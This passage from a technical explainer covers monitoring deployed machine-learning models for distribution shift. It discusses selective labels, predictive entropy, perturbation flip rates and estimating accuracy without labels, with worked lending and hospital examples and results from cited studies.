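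In the experiments, each step had one labelled input and 15 unlabelled ones. As noise gradually increased in a stream of photographs, the true risk passed the limit at step 600. The new method raised an alarm at about step 760, compared with 800 for the method that uses only true labels. A monitor with no labels did not raise an alarm during the run. When a small language model began to receive harder questions, its risk passed the limit at step 280. The new method raised an alarm at about step 500, and the method that uses only true labels did so at about 530.

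The method therefore saves a modest number of steps, 40 of 200 in the first case and 30 of 250 in the second. The savings depend on the quality of the labelling model. In the language-model test, the average alarm came at step 509 with the weakest labeller and step 450 with the strongest. With an inaccurate labeller and a fixed η, the method could be slower than using true labels alone, because generated labels widen the range of possible estimates and so loosen the bounds. All of these times are for an operator who accepts a chance of a false alarm as high as 25 percent. A stricter limit would make every method slower.

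### Outcomes seen only for some decisions

A lender can't learn whether an applicant it refused would have repaid the loan, so its own decisions determine which outcomes it sees. This problem is known as selective labels. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives bail as another example, since a court can learn whether a defendant reoffends before trial only if the judge releases that person. Medicine has an older version called verification bias. According to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), researchers had described by 1983 how estimates of a test's accuracy can be wrong if only selected patients have the definitive test.

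Suppose the lender decides that a 40 percent risk of default is too high and refuses all 500 hard applicants. It now sees outcomes only for the 500 easy ones, of whom 25 default, so its measured error is 5 percent. Across all 1,000 applicants, the model's predictions would still be wrong 22.5 percent of the time. If the default rate among hard applicants then doubles to 80 percent, the measured error stays at 5 percent.

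One remedy is to approve some of the refused applicants at random. If the lender approves one hard applicant in ten, it gets 50 outcomes and can count each one ten times to represent the whole group.

| | Before | After hard applicants' default rate doubles |
|---|---|---|
| True error, all applicants | 22.5% | 42.5% |
| Measured error, easy applicants only | 5% | 5% |
| Measured error with random approvals, unweighted | 8.2% | 11.8% |
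| Measured error with random approvals, weighted | 22.5% | 42.5% |

The weighted figures are averages over many possible random draws. In any one month, the estimate has a standard deviation of about 3.5 points, compared with 1.2 if the lender granted every loan. The lender also bears the losses on 50 loans it would rather have refused.

Selective labels can also make a model look worse than it is. Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022), in *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*, simulated a classifier with a true accuracy of 75 percent. Its measured accuracy was 85 percent when easy cases were more likely to have labels, and 63 percent when hard cases were. They then used Stanford hospital records to simulate models that send doctors alerts advising against blood tests with predictable results. If doctors follow the alerts, the easiest cases never get a result.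 The AUROC on the remaining cases understated the true value by up to 20 percent, enough that a hospital might withdraw a model that worked well. Randomly withholding some alerts, and weighting those cases to match, recovered the true AUROC. The estimates became noisier as the share of withheld alerts shrank.

A lender that won't approve anyone at random can try to estimate the missing outcomes instead. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) describes reject inference by extrapolation, which fits a model to the known outcomes and uses it to predict the unknown ones. The lender would be predicting the behaviour of hard applicants from that of easy ones. Prati and de Faria warn that without random checks, nobody can validate such a correction for cases the system always rejects.

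Delays can also distort the error rate. A lender learns of a default when payments stop but can't be sure of full repayment until the loan ends, so the first outcomes to arrive include too many defaults. Prati and de Faria's correction for missing labels works only partly when the delay depends on the outcome. The lender can avoid the problem by waiting until every loan in a monthly batch has reached the same age, but this delays the alarm further.

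Forecasting largely avoids the problem of selective labels, because the outcome can be observed whatever the forecast was. A power company, for example, can compare its forecast of tomorrow's demand with actual demand the day after. The delay is the forecast's horizon, which ranges from years for a long-term forecast to almost nothing for a language model predicting the next token of an existing text. Forecasts that people act on are harder to score. If customers use less electricity after a warning of a power shortage, the shortage may not happen, and the forecast will count as an error.

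## Tracking predictive entropy without labels

Unlike prediction error, predictive entropy is available as soon as the model has scored an application. If the model gives k classes the probabilities p₁ to p_k, the entropy is

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + p_k log p_k)

Natural logarithms give the result in nats, and base-2 logarithms give it in bits (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). Suppose a model with three classes returns the probabilities (0.90, 0.05, 0.05). The three terms are about 0.095, 0.150 and 0.150, so the entropy is about 0.39 nats. For (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) it is about 1.03 nats, close to the maximum of 1.10 for three equal probabilities. Dividing by the maximum gives the normalised entropy, here 0.36 and 0.94, which makes models with different numbers of classes easier to compare. A language model returns a new set of probabilities for every token in its answer, each with its own entropy.

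With two classes, entropy contains the same information as confidence, because entropy rises from zero to its maximum as confidence falls from 1 to 0.5. With more classes, predictions with the same confidence can have different entropies, because entropy also depends on how the model spreads the remaining probability. For example, the predictions (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) both have a confidence of 0.5, but their entropies are 0.69 and 1.04 nats.

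Neither number depends on which class is more likely. If the lender's model began to give easy applicants a 95 percent probability of default instead of 5 percent, the entropy of those predictions would stay at 0.29 bits. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) describes a monitor for language models that choose among listed options. Besides tracking normalised entropy, the monitor therefore compares the counts of each predicted label in a 50-decision window with their usual frequencies.

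### Why entropy can rise or fall on unfamiliar data

A classifier learns to tell classes apart by features in its training data. Blur, noise or bad lighting weakens those features, so several classes become plausible and the predicted probability spreads across them. The effect on a single input is often small. *Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning* (2026) reports how well a standard model's confidence separated corrupted photographs from clean ones. Confidence scored 56 for the mildest corruption and 75 for the most severe, on a measure where guessing scores 50 if the two groups are equally large. Because the evidence from each input is weak, a monitor needs to combine a window of inputs before raising an alarm.

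However, entropy depends on where an input falls relative to the boundaries between classes, so an unfamiliar input can have low entropy if it is far from all of them. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) showed that a common type of neural network almost always gives high confidence to such inputs. These networks divide the space of inputs into regions within which the class scores are a linear function of the input. An input multiplied by larger and larger numbers eventually stays in one region, where the gap between the top two scores usually keeps growing. With two classes, a gap of 1 gives a confidence of 73 percent and a gap of 10 gives 99.995 percent.

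Suppose a software update makes the lender's application form send incomes in cents instead of dollars. A neural network would receive incomes a hundred times too large and could become almost certain about every applicant. Images are less exposed to this problem because pixel values have a fixed range. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) notes that confidence can't become arbitrarily high with bounded inputs, though it can still be high. One remedy is to give the network an extra class that takes most of the probability far from the training data. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that this prevents arbitrarily high confidence.

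Confident errors also occur in business data. In *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, Lee (2026) studied eight supply-chain tasks using decision-tree models trained on data from before February 2020 and tested on data from after July 2020. For each case, conformal prediction returned a set of labels that was supposed to include the right one 90 percent of the time. On three tasks, that share fell by more than 70 percentage points, and entropy fell by 0.75, 1.27 and 1.98. On four less affected tasks, entropy rose by between 0.03 and 0.47. Lee attributes the three failures to the models' heavy reliance on one feature, which led them to make arbitrary but confident predictions when it took unfamiliar values.

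An operator who watches only for a rise in entropy would therefore have missed the three worst failures. DataEval's *Uncertainty-Based Drift Detection* describes a monitor that raises an alarm only when entropy is significantly higher than in the reference, and warns that it may miss confident errors. A test for changes in either direction would detect a large fall in entropy, but it would also raise an alarm when the lender attracts safer borrowers.

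### Calibration under shift

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that when it is 80 percent confident, it is right about 80 percent of the time. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tested whether calibration holds under distribution shift. They distorted photographs in 16 ways, each at five strengths. Accuracy and calibration got worse as the distortions grew stronger. Temperature scaling, a standard correction that rescales a model's class scores using validation data, worked well on ordinary test images but not on heavily distorted ones.

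Ensembles, which average the predictions of several separately trained networks, performed best under strong distortion. Five networks gave most of the benefit, although larger ensembles did slightly better. Ovadia and colleagues also tested models trained on handwritten digits with images that weren't digits, and most methods produced predictions with very low entropy.

Entropy can reveal shift even when a model is poorly calibrated, because the monitor compares the model's entropy with its own earlier entropy. *An Empirical Study of Uncertainty Estimation Techniques for Detecting Drift* (Winter, Jourdan and colleagues, 2023) found that the best-calibrated of five methods was no better than the others for deciding when to retrain. Calibration matters more when an operator wants to estimate accuracy from confidence, as average thresholded confidence does by counting the inputs above a chosen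 confidence level.

### Noise and lack of knowledge

High entropy can come from noise or ambiguity in the data (aleatoric uncertainty) or from a lack of knowledge that more training data could reduce (epistemic uncertainty).

The lender's hard applicants default 40 percent of the time. Even a model that predicted this rate exactly would have an entropy of 0.97 bits for each of them. If more hard applicants arrive, average entropy rises, and retraining on the same features can't bring it back down. The lender would need new information, such as bank records. If the new applicants are instead self-employed people who were rare in the training data, retraining on their outcomes could improve the model's predictions.

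A single network's entropy doesn't separate the two causes, but an ensemble can help:

entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the separate predictions + disagreement

Suppose two networks both give default a probability of 50 percent. The average prediction has an entropy of 1 bit, and none of it comes from disagreement. Now suppose one network gives 95 percent and the other 5 percent. The average prediction and its entropy are unchanged, but each network has an entropy of only 0.29 bits, so disagreement accounts for the other 0.71. Disagreement suggests a lack of knowledge, because the networks learned different answers from the same data. Agreement is weaker evidence of knowledge, since all the networks may have learned the same mistake.

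Monte Carlo dropout gets a similar set of predictions from one network by running it many times on the same input, randomly switching off some of its units each time. This avoids training several networks but still requires many runs.

*Quantum parameter estimation with uncertainty quantification from continuous measurement data* (2025) tested an ensemble that estimates the properties of a quantum system from detector signals. When the signals had timing errors absent from the training data, epistemic uncertainty responded more strongly than aleatoric uncertainty. An operator could use this difference to look for a faulty detector.

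The distinction also affects which inputs are worth labelling after an alarm. In tests on artistic versions of familiar objects, *WISE-ATTA* (2026) found that the inputs with the highest entropy tended to be ambiguous and gave little guidance for updating the model. The best results came from labelling inputs with moderate entropy on which the model's predictions had recently changed.

### The mean, the whole distribution and each predicted class

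The simplest monitor tracks average entropy. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026), for example, compares the mean in a recent window with the mean in a reference window, alongside other signals. But changes in opposite directions can cancel in a mean, as they can in an average rank. If every reference input has an entropy of 0.4, while half the live inputs have 0.1 and the other half 0.7, both means are 0.4.

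A test of the whole distribution would detect this. The KS statistic is 0.5, far above the alarm threshold of 0.14 for 1,000 reference inputs and 100 live ones. Another option is the Wasserstein distance, which is 0.3 here. It measures how far the scores would have to move, on average, to turn one distribution into the other.

DataEval's *Detect drift with prediction uncertainty* shows how to judge whether such a distance is large. It first measures the distance between two sets of ordinary photographs, then divides later distances by that baseline. For an object detector, a third set of ordinary photographs gave a ratio of 0.20, and drone images taken over open water gave 3.43. Each set had only 200 images and the shift was obvious, so the example doesn't show how the method handles subtle changes.

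Tracking entropy separately for each predicted class can reveal changes that an overall average dilutes. Suppose a model labels 900 inputs A, with a mean entropy of 0.2, and 100 inputs B, with a mean of 0.5. The overall mean is 0.23. If the mean for B rises to 0.8, the overall mean rises only to 0.26. If B instead becomes four times as common, the overall mean rises to 0.32, but the mean for each class stays the same, which shows that only the mix of predictions has changed.

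Testing each predicted class separately has drawbacks. Rare classes take longer to fill a window, and each additional test adds another chance of a false alarm. Because the inputs are grouped by prediction, an input that a shift pushes across a class boundary will be counted in the wrong group.

### Using entropy to decide when to retrain

In *Detecting Concept Drift With Neural Network Model Uncertainty*, Baier, Schlör and colleagues (2021) fed entropy instead of the error rate into ADWIN, Bifet and Gavaldà's adaptive-window method. They trained a neural network on the first 5 percent of a data stream and used the next 10 percent to set the detector's sensitivity. For each later input, they ran the network 50 times with dropout and calculated the entropy of the average prediction. When ADWIN found a change in mean entropy, they obtained labels for a batch of recent inputs, 1 percent of the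 stream, and retrained the network.

On artificial classification data with known changes, the entropy monitor detected every change that affected the labels, with an average delay of 247 inputs and no false alarms. A KS test on the inputs was faster, with a delay of 50 inputs, but raised 11 false alarms because it also reacted to changes that did not affect the labels.

They then used eight real streams and scored predictions with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for guessing. The methods in the table's three middle columns retrain the same number of times. The method in the last column monitors error using every true label and often retrains more.

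| Stream | No retraining | Evenly spaced | KS test on inputs | Entropy | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insects, sudden changes | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Insects, gradual changes | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Insects, both kinds | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Insects, recurring changes | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Network attacks | 0.66 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
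| Gas sensors | 0.26 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Electricity prices | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| Images of buildings | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.60 |

With the same number of retrainings, using entropy to decide when to retrain matched or beat the alternatives on every stream. But much of the gain over a frozen model came from retraining at any time, and evenly spaced retraining did nearly as well on the gas sensor data and the insect data with recurring changes.

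Winter and colleagues repeated the approach on seven of these streams and found that timing retraining by the alarms helped less. Retraining after alarms beat evenly spaced retraining on three streams, did worse on two and made little difference on the other two. They tested this only with their best-calibrated method, which was not always the best at prediction.

Winter and colleagues also compared ways of calculating entropy. A single ordinary network did about as well as dropout or an ensemble, and the ensemble experiments took more than twice as long. In every case, they monitored the entropy of the final prediction, so they did not test whether disagreement alone was a better signal.

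### Matching entropy by betting

*Protected Test-Time Adaptation via Online Entropy Matching* (Bar, Shaer and Romano, 2024) uses testing by betting to detect a change in entropy and then adjust the model. The method first records the entropies of unlabelled reference images, then gives each new image a rank u, the share of reference entropies no higher than its own. It bets on these ranks with the same formula as a conformal test martingale and learns ε, the size and direction of the bet, from earlier ranks.

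The wealth stayed below 1 on unaltered photographs but reached as much as 10²⁰⁰ on photographs with the mildest of five brightness changes. This was overwhelming evidence of a shift, but not of serious harm. Brightness was the least damaging of the 15 corruptions, and the model still classified 69 percent of images correctly under the strongest brightness change.

Earlier methods had adapted models by minimising entropy on live data, since predictions with low entropy are more often right. Taken too far, this can produce a model that assigns every input to the same class with complete certainty. Bar and colleagues instead move live entropies towards the reference distribution. They give an image with rank u a target rank of

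Q(u) = ½εu² + (1 − ½ε)u

If entropies have been too high, ε is positive. With ε = 1, an image at rank 0.8 gets a target of 0.72, and the method adjusts the model slightly to lower that image's entropy. If there is no shift, ε stays near zero and the target stays close to the rank.

Across the 15 corruptions at full strength, the method raised one network's average accuracy from 52 to 67 percent, while the best rival method reached 64 percent. It raised a second network's average from 31 to 39 percent, but that network's accuracy on images with added snow fell from 40 to 22 percent. The method adjusts the network toward normal entropies, which do not guarantee correct answers, so an operator should also monitor a frozen copy of the original model. Bar and colleagues warn that a change in class frequencies could also trigger adaptation when none is needed.

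### Harmful and harmless shifts

Nguyen and colleagues tested entropy on 14 datasets, using batches of 128 inputs and an alarm threshold that allowed a 5 percent false-alarm rate. They counted a shift as harmful if accuracy fell by more than 4.8 points. On six of the seven harmful shifts, entropy raised an alarm for at least 97 percent of batches. On the seventh, heart-disease data from different hospitals, it missed 23 percent of batches even though accuracy had fallen by 15.6 points.

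Entropy gave many more false alarms on harmless shifts. It flagged every harmless batch in two of the seven datasets and 20 to 61 percent of them in the others. A test on the full set of class probabilities flagged slightly fewer harmless batches, an average of 53 percent compared with 58 percent for entropy, but it also caught fewer harmful ones, 88 percent compared with 96 percent.

Like every label-free statistic, entropy can't reveal pure concept shift. DataEval recommends it for detecting concept shift when labels are late, but this works only if the inputs also change. Baier and colleagues state the same condition for their own method, and assume that in most real settings a change in the labels comes with a change in the inputs.

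## Testing how predictions respond to small input changes

The remaining signal, perturbation sensitivity, depends on which small changes the operator makes to each input. Besides rounding an applicant's income, the lender might move the application date by a day. An operator might slightly blur or brighten a photograph, or darken it slightly, and might reword a language model's prompt or reorder the answer options.

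### Flip rate, change in confidence and gradient

The flip rate registers only changes in the predicted label, so a monitor can also track how far the confidence moves. If c is the model's confidence on the original and c₁ to c_K are its confidences on K altered copies, the mean change in confidence is

(|c − c₁| + |c − c₂| + … + |c − c_K|) / K

Suppose the lender's model predicts "repay" with a confidence of 0.70. On four copies it predicts "repay" at 0.74, "repay" at 0.66, "default" at 0.55 and "repay" at 0.69. The flip rate is 25 percent and the mean change in confidence is 0.06. If the model had predicted "default" at 0.70 on the third copy, the change in confidence would have been zero even though the label flipped. Tracking the probability of "repay" would catch this change, because it would have dropped from 0.70 to 0.30.

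The local gradient measure needs no copies. It uses calculus to find how fast each class probability pᵢ changes as each input number xⱼ changes, and combines these rates into one number:

G = √(sum over all i and j of (∂pᵢ/∂xⱼ)²)

Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018) show in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* that if someone adds random noise with a tiny variance v to every input number, the expected squared change in the class probabilities is about v × G². Calculating G requires access to the model's internals and doesn't work for inputs, such as job type, that can't change by tiny amounts.

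### Running the test

The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a fixed set of alterations that don't change the correct label.
2. Run the model on each reference input and its altered copies, and record a flip rate for each input.
3. Do the same for the live window, with the same alterations at the same strength.
4. Compare the two sets of flip rates, for example with a KS test.

The main drawback is the extra model runs. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, altered each image in six ways, so each image took seven runs, and measured a slowdown of 8 to 15 times. An operator can reduce the number of extra runs by testing only a random sample of inputs.

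The table shows how often each alteration changed the predicted label. The models were image-recognition networks with only the last layer trained for the task.

| Alteration | Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | Larger photographs (STL-10) | Scenes | Retinal scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation by 2° | 9.8% | 3.6% | 5.2% | 0% |
| 10% brighter | 2.8% | 0.9% | 1.2% | 3.7% |
| Faint noise | 6.1% | 1.8% | 2.0% | 21.9% |
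| 10% more contrast | 2.5% | 0.7% | 1.1% | 3.6% |
| Slight blur | 9.1% | 2.2% | 2.5% | 14.9% |
| JPEG compression | 21.7% | 5.1% | 3.2% | 2.3% |

The size of an alteration is a poor predictor of its effect. JPEG compression changed the pixels of the CIFAR-10 images about half as much as brightening did, but it flipped nearly eight times as many labels. Rotating the retinal scans by 2° had no effect because the images were so small that every pixel stayed where it was. One or two alterations can account for most of an average flip rate, so the operator should also record the rate for each alteration.

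Whether an alteration preserves the correct label depends on the task. A photograph of a dog turned upside down still shows a dog, but a handwritten 6 turned upside down becomes a 9. Kalita and Singh asked a vision-language model to classify 360 altered images and 60 unaltered ones, and it gave all 420 their original class. They did not include the retinal scans in this check.

The alterations must be strong enough to flip some predictions, but not so strong that they flip even good ones. Talks, Marchesini and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Source-Free Ranking of Biomedical Segmentation Models Under Distribution Shift*, found that a broad range of strengths worked for ranking models that outline cells and other structures. Ng, Cho and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting Out-of-Domain Generalization with Local Manifold Smoothness*, corrupted between 5 and 85 percent of the text in product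 reviews. As the corruption increased, sensitivity became a better guide to which models were accurate, then a worse one. Using 100 corrupted copies of each review instead of one made little difference.

### When the alterations do harm

An alteration that looks harmless to a person can make an input quite unlike the training data. This has caused problems for test-time augmentation, which averages a model's predictions over several altered copies of an input to try to improve accuracy. Medeiros (2026), in *I Can't Believe TTA Is Not Better*, tested it with four models on three kinds of medical image, using standard flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes. With 50 copies per image, accuracy fell in 11 of the 12 combinations. The largest drop was from 87.0 to 55.4 percent, for a ResNet-18 network on images of colorectal tissue. The only improvement was 1.6 percentage points, for ResNet-18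 on skin lesions.

The tissue classifier lost as much as 43 points when it was given a single altered copy instead of the original. Most copies shared the same error, so averaging over 50 of them helped somewhat but could not remove it. Changes in brightness, contrast and blur did less harm than flips, rotations and crops. Medeiros mainly blames batch normalisation, which rescales a network's internal values using averages from unaltered training images. This can't be the whole explanation, because two simpler models without batch normalisation lost 8 and 9 points on images of blood cells. The images were also only 28 pixels wide, so a small rotation changed many of their pixels.

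A monitor doesn't use the altered copies to make decisions, so they can't lower the deployed model's accuracy. But if the alterations already change many predictions in the reference period, the flip rate has less room to rise. An operator with labelled reference data can check for this by measuring accuracy on the altered copies, and can choose milder alterations if it is much lower than on the originals.

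### How large a change a flip requires

A classifier gives each class a score, called a logit, before it converts the scores into probabilities. The logit margin is the gap between the two highest scores. Altering the input changes every score a little, and the size of this logit displacement is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Kalita and Singh prove that a label can flip only if

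margin ≤ √2 × size of displacement

To see why, let a be the class the model originally predicts and b the class that overtakes it. Their scores are z_a and z_b, and the alteration changes them by d_a and d_b. After a flip, b scores at least as high as a:

z_b + d_b ≥ z_a + d_a

Rearranging gives

z_a − z_b ≤ d_b − d_a

The left side is at least as large as the margin, because b was at best the runner-up. For a given size of displacement, the right side is largest when a falls and b rises by the same amount and no other score changes. If each changes by d, the gap closes by 2d and the size of the displacement is √(d² + d²) = √2 × d. The gap therefore closes by at most √2 times the size of the displacement.

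Suppose a model with two classes scores "repay" 2.5 higher than "default", which gives a confidence of 92 percent. A displacement of 1.2 can change the gap between the scores by at most 1.70, so the label can't flip. A displacement of 2.0 can change the gap by up to 2.83, which flips the label if "repay" falls by 1.41 and "default" rises by 1.41. If both scores rise by 1.41, the displacement is again 2.0, but the gap and the label stay the same.

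Kalita and Singh also use the inequality to predict which labels won't flip, without making any copies of the new image. For each image in an unlabelled calibration set, they measure the largest displacement and multiply it by √2. They find a cutoff that about 95 percent of these values don't exceed, and certify any new image whose margin is above it. If the new images come from the same distribution as the calibration set, the chance that an image is certified and then flips is at most 5 percent. This guarantee no longer applies after a distribution shift. Across 84 runs, the rule certified 23 percent of images on average, and no run had more than 0.3 percent of images certified and then flipped.

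### Are confident predictions more sensitive?

The inequality suggests that confident predictions should flip less often, because they tend to have larger margins. But *Dynamic Probabilistic Noise Injection for Membership Inference Defense* (Forough and Haddadi, 2025) argues that predictions with low entropy are more sensitive to small input changes. Its method, DynaNoise, adds random noise to a model's logits to make it harder to tell whether a record was in the training data. It adds more noise when entropy is low, using a sensitivity score of one minus the normalised entropy.

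Contrary to the claim, confident predictions should flip labels less often and change less in probability than uncertain ones, unless their logits also move much farther. Suppose an alteration reduces the margin between the two logits of a two-class model by 0.5. A confidence of 95 percent falls to 92 percent, while a confidence of 60 percent falls to 48 percent and the label flips. Near 95 percent, a small change in the margin moves the probability only about a fifth as much as it does near 50 percent, so the logits would have to move about five times as far to change the probability equally. Kalita and Singh found almost no relation between the margin and how far the logits moved in their convolutional networks, with a rank correlation of −0.02.

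Forough and Haddadi support their claim with plots of entropy against the gradient of the logits for two image classifiers and a text classifier. A steep gradient in the logits doesn't imply a large change in the probabilities, because converting logits to probabilities shrinks changes when the model is nearly certain. They also cite Novak and colleagues, who measured the gradient of the probabilities and found that networks misclassified most of the images with the largest gradients. Some misclassified images, though, had gradients many orders of magnitude smaller than correctly classified images did, as one would expect if the network was almost certain of the wrong answer.

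DynaNoise may still protect privacy, since low entropy can be a sign of training-set membership whether or not it correlates with sensitivity. But a monitor can't save computation by treating low entropy as a sign of a high flip rate.

### What sensitivity adds to confidence

The original output already contains the margin, so sensitivity can add information about errors only through the displacement. If two inputs have identical logits but only one is classified correctly, confidence, entropy and margin are the same for both. Sensitivity can help tell them apart only if wrong predictions tend to move differently from right ones. Kalita and Singh tested this by grouping images with similar margins. Within these groups, the size of the displacement separated right from wrong predictions with an AUROC of 0.515, barely better than guessing.

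They also compared sensitivity with confidence in 201 evaluations. Their consistency score is the average of two numbers: the share of copies that keep the original label, and one minus the mean change in confidence. The table shows each score's AUROC for telling right predictions from wrong ones on ordinary images.

| Models | Evaluations | Confidence | Consistency score | Share of labels kept |
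|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional networks, last layer trained | 48 | 0.876 | 0.819 | 0.700 |
| Vision transformers, last layer trained | 36 | 0.891 | 0.855 | 0.707 |
| Networks fully trained on CIFAR-10 | 42 | 0.920 | 0.904 | 0.781 |
| Mixed collection of 13 models | 39 | 0.865 | 0.778 | 0.704 |
| Ensembles of last layers | 36 | 0.851 | 0.786 | 0.678 |

Confidence did better than perturbation sensitivity in every model family and took a fraction of the compute. For the convolutional networks in the first row, the difference was 0.057 (95 percent confidence interval 0.043 to 0.073). Among predictions with at least 90 percent confidence, the share of labels kept scored 0.508, no better than guessing, while the margin scored 0.773. Redefining the change in confidence closed only a small part of the gap, and altering the inputs more strongly widened it.

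Averaging worked better than measuring disagreement. On the fully trained CIFAR-10 networks, confidence averaged over flipped and slightly shifted copies reached 0.939, compared with 0.920 for ordinary confidence. Medeiros's results show that averaging can also do harm, so an operator would need to test it on labelled data first.

Sensitivity helped when something had distorted the model's confidence. On images with added noise, the networks were overconfident by 38 percentage points on average, and the consistency score's AUROC was 0.05 to 0.11 higher than the margin's. Blur was the most useful alteration, with an AUROC of 0.878 on its own, compared with 0.753 for the margin. Blurring removes some of the noise, so if the predicted label then changes, the noise probably determined the original prediction.

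Adversarial images gave a similar result. Kalita and Singh let an attacker change each pixel by at most 2 of its 255 brightness levels to cause a wrong prediction. The consistency score separated attacked images from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.83. Confidence reached only 0.37, worse than guessing, because the attack made the network more confident in the wrong class. Tracking changes in the network's internal features did best, with an AUROC of 0.91.

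An attacker who knows about the test can try to make the wrong prediction stable. With changes limited to 4 brightness levels, a strong version of this attack reduced the consistency score's AUROC to 0.09. But only 6 percent of these attacks changed the predicted label, compared with 98 percent of ordinary ones. Kalita and Singh tried only one attack of this kind and don't claim that others would face the same trade-off between evading the test and changing the label.

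The benefit under noise was also hard to reproduce without labelled noisy images. Kalita and Singh trained a small model to combine sensitivity with confidence. When it learned from labelled images with the same noise, adding sensitivity raised the AUROC by 0.13. Training on labelled images with other types of noise gave about half that gain, 0.067. The gain was only 0.009 when the model learned from clean images alone, and 0.002 when it learned from other families of corruption, such as blur and weather effects. When the model was tested on blur without having trained on it, adding sensitivity lowered the AUROC by 0.046.

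A stable prediction can also be wrong. On retinal scans, the models in which only the last layer was trained had accuracies between 57 and 66 percent, but consistency scores of at least 0.93. Training whole networks on the scans narrowed the gap between accuracy and consistency but did not close it. The gap was partly due to different class frequencies in the training and test scans. Drusen, which are deposits under the retina, appeared in 8 percent of training scans but a quarter of test scans. One model recognised 12 percent of the drusen cases, and its wrong answers on them were as stable as its other predictions. Correcting for the class frequencies closed about 40 percent of the gap.

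Kalita and Singh reproduced the effect by removing 98 percent of the bird and cat photographs from a training set. The model then recognised only 9 percent of birds and cats, but still gave 82 percent of their altered copies the same label it had given the originals.

### From single images to a window

Most of these results concern whether one prediction is right, whereas a shift monitor has to decide whether a whole window differs from the reference. Two windows could have the same distribution of confidence but different displacements, and then the flip rate could reveal a shift that confidence would not. The finding that displacement is a weak indicator of correctness doesn't rule this out.

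Kalita and Singh ran one test of shift alarms, setting the threshold on some types of image corruption and testing it on others. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of an alarm's accuracy on shifted data and its accuracy on unshifted data, so guessing scores 0.5. On these corruptions, the measures that need extra model runs did worse, with 0.76 for the share of labels kept and 0.72 for the consistency score, compared with 0.94 for confidence and 0.91 for the margin.

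Confidence can show that a window contains many adversarial images even when it is useless for deciding which images to trust. When the attacker could change each pixel by up to 8 brightness levels, confidence had an AUROC of 0.02, meaning that the model was more confident on an attacked image than on a clean one about 98 percent of the time. If most images in a window were attacked, a test for changes in either direction would easily detect this rise in confidence. The consistency score separated attacked from clean images less well, with an AUROC of 0.73. It did better than confidence only against the weakest attack, which raised confidence less.

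The flip rate is therefore more useful alongside confidence than as a replacement for it. It is most likely to be worth the extra computation where noisy sensors or deliberate tampering are plausible. In the statistical test, all the copies of one input should count as a single case, as several images of one patient would.

### Predicting accuracy from stable predictions

Earlier studies found a close relation between stable predictions and accuracy across whole datasets. *On the Strong Correlation Between Model Invariance and Generalization* (Deng, Gould and Zheng, 2022) defines a score called effective invariance. The score is the square root of the product of the two confidences if the model gives an image and its altered copy the same label, and zero otherwise. For example, confidences of 0.9 and 0.8 in the same class give a score of about 0.85.

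Deng and colleagues altered photographs by removing the colour or rotating them in steps of 90 degrees, which are much larger changes than most monitors would use. Across 150 models, those with higher invariance scores were usually more accurate, both on ordinary photographs and on shifted ones such as sketches and artworks. To monitor a deployed model, we also need to know whether its own score falls when its accuracy does. They tested six models on many sets of corrupted photographs, and for each model the correlation between score and accuracy was above 0.9.

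Because effective invariance includes confidence, this correlation doesn't show how much the altered copies contributed. Across models, effective invariance tracked accuracy on shifted data better than either confidence or label agreement alone. Deng and colleagues did not make the same comparison for one model across many datasets, the case that matters most for monitoring.

Ng and colleagues used only the model's predicted labels. They made ten altered copies of each input and measured the share that received the most common label. They tested more than 3,000 models on photographs, product reviews and pairs of sentences, with over 100 combinations of training and test data. On photographs, this share had a rank correlation of 0.75 with accuracy on shifted data, compared with 0.54 for a confidence-based method.

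The result depended heavily on the type of alteration. Random combinations of standard image changes gave the correlation of 0.75, but erasing patches or using only flips and crops gave about 0.2. The method also worked poorly for some models on data very different from their training data. When convolutional networks trained on general text were tested on sentences based on clinical notes, the correlation was at most 0.25, whichever alterations Ng and colleagues used.

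They also predicted accuracy as a percentage, with an average error of 4.0 points on photographs, compared with 4.4 for the confidence method. But they converted stability into accuracy by fitting a line to other models' results on the same test data, which requires labels for that data. An operator without labels for the live window couldn't do this. The confidence method needed labels only from the original validation set.

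Kalita and Singh estimated accuracy on corrupted photographs using average thresholded confidence, with the threshold set on clean data. Their estimates were off by an average of 4.9 percentage points when they used confidence as the score, and 12.4 points when they used the consistency score, which measures sensitivity to small input changes.

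## Estimating lost accuracy without labels

Confidence, entropy and flip rates can show that a model is behaving differently, but an operator usually wants to know how many more mistakes it is making. Several methods estimate this from unlabelled live data. They need labels only from the reference period, unlike the methods that combine generated labels with a few true ones.

### Three estimates from confidence

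Suppose a hospital uses a classifier to predict from a scan whether a patient is ill. On 1,000 labelled validation scans, the classifier was right 90 percent of the time and had a mean confidence of 0.92. On this month's scans, which have no labels yet, its mean confidence is 0.86.

The simplest method, average confidence, estimates accuracy as the classifier's mean confidence on the live scans, which is 86 percent. This estimate is right if the classifier is calibrated on the live scans. But the classifier was slightly overconfident even on the validation scans, where its mean confidence was 92 percent and its accuracy was 90 percent.

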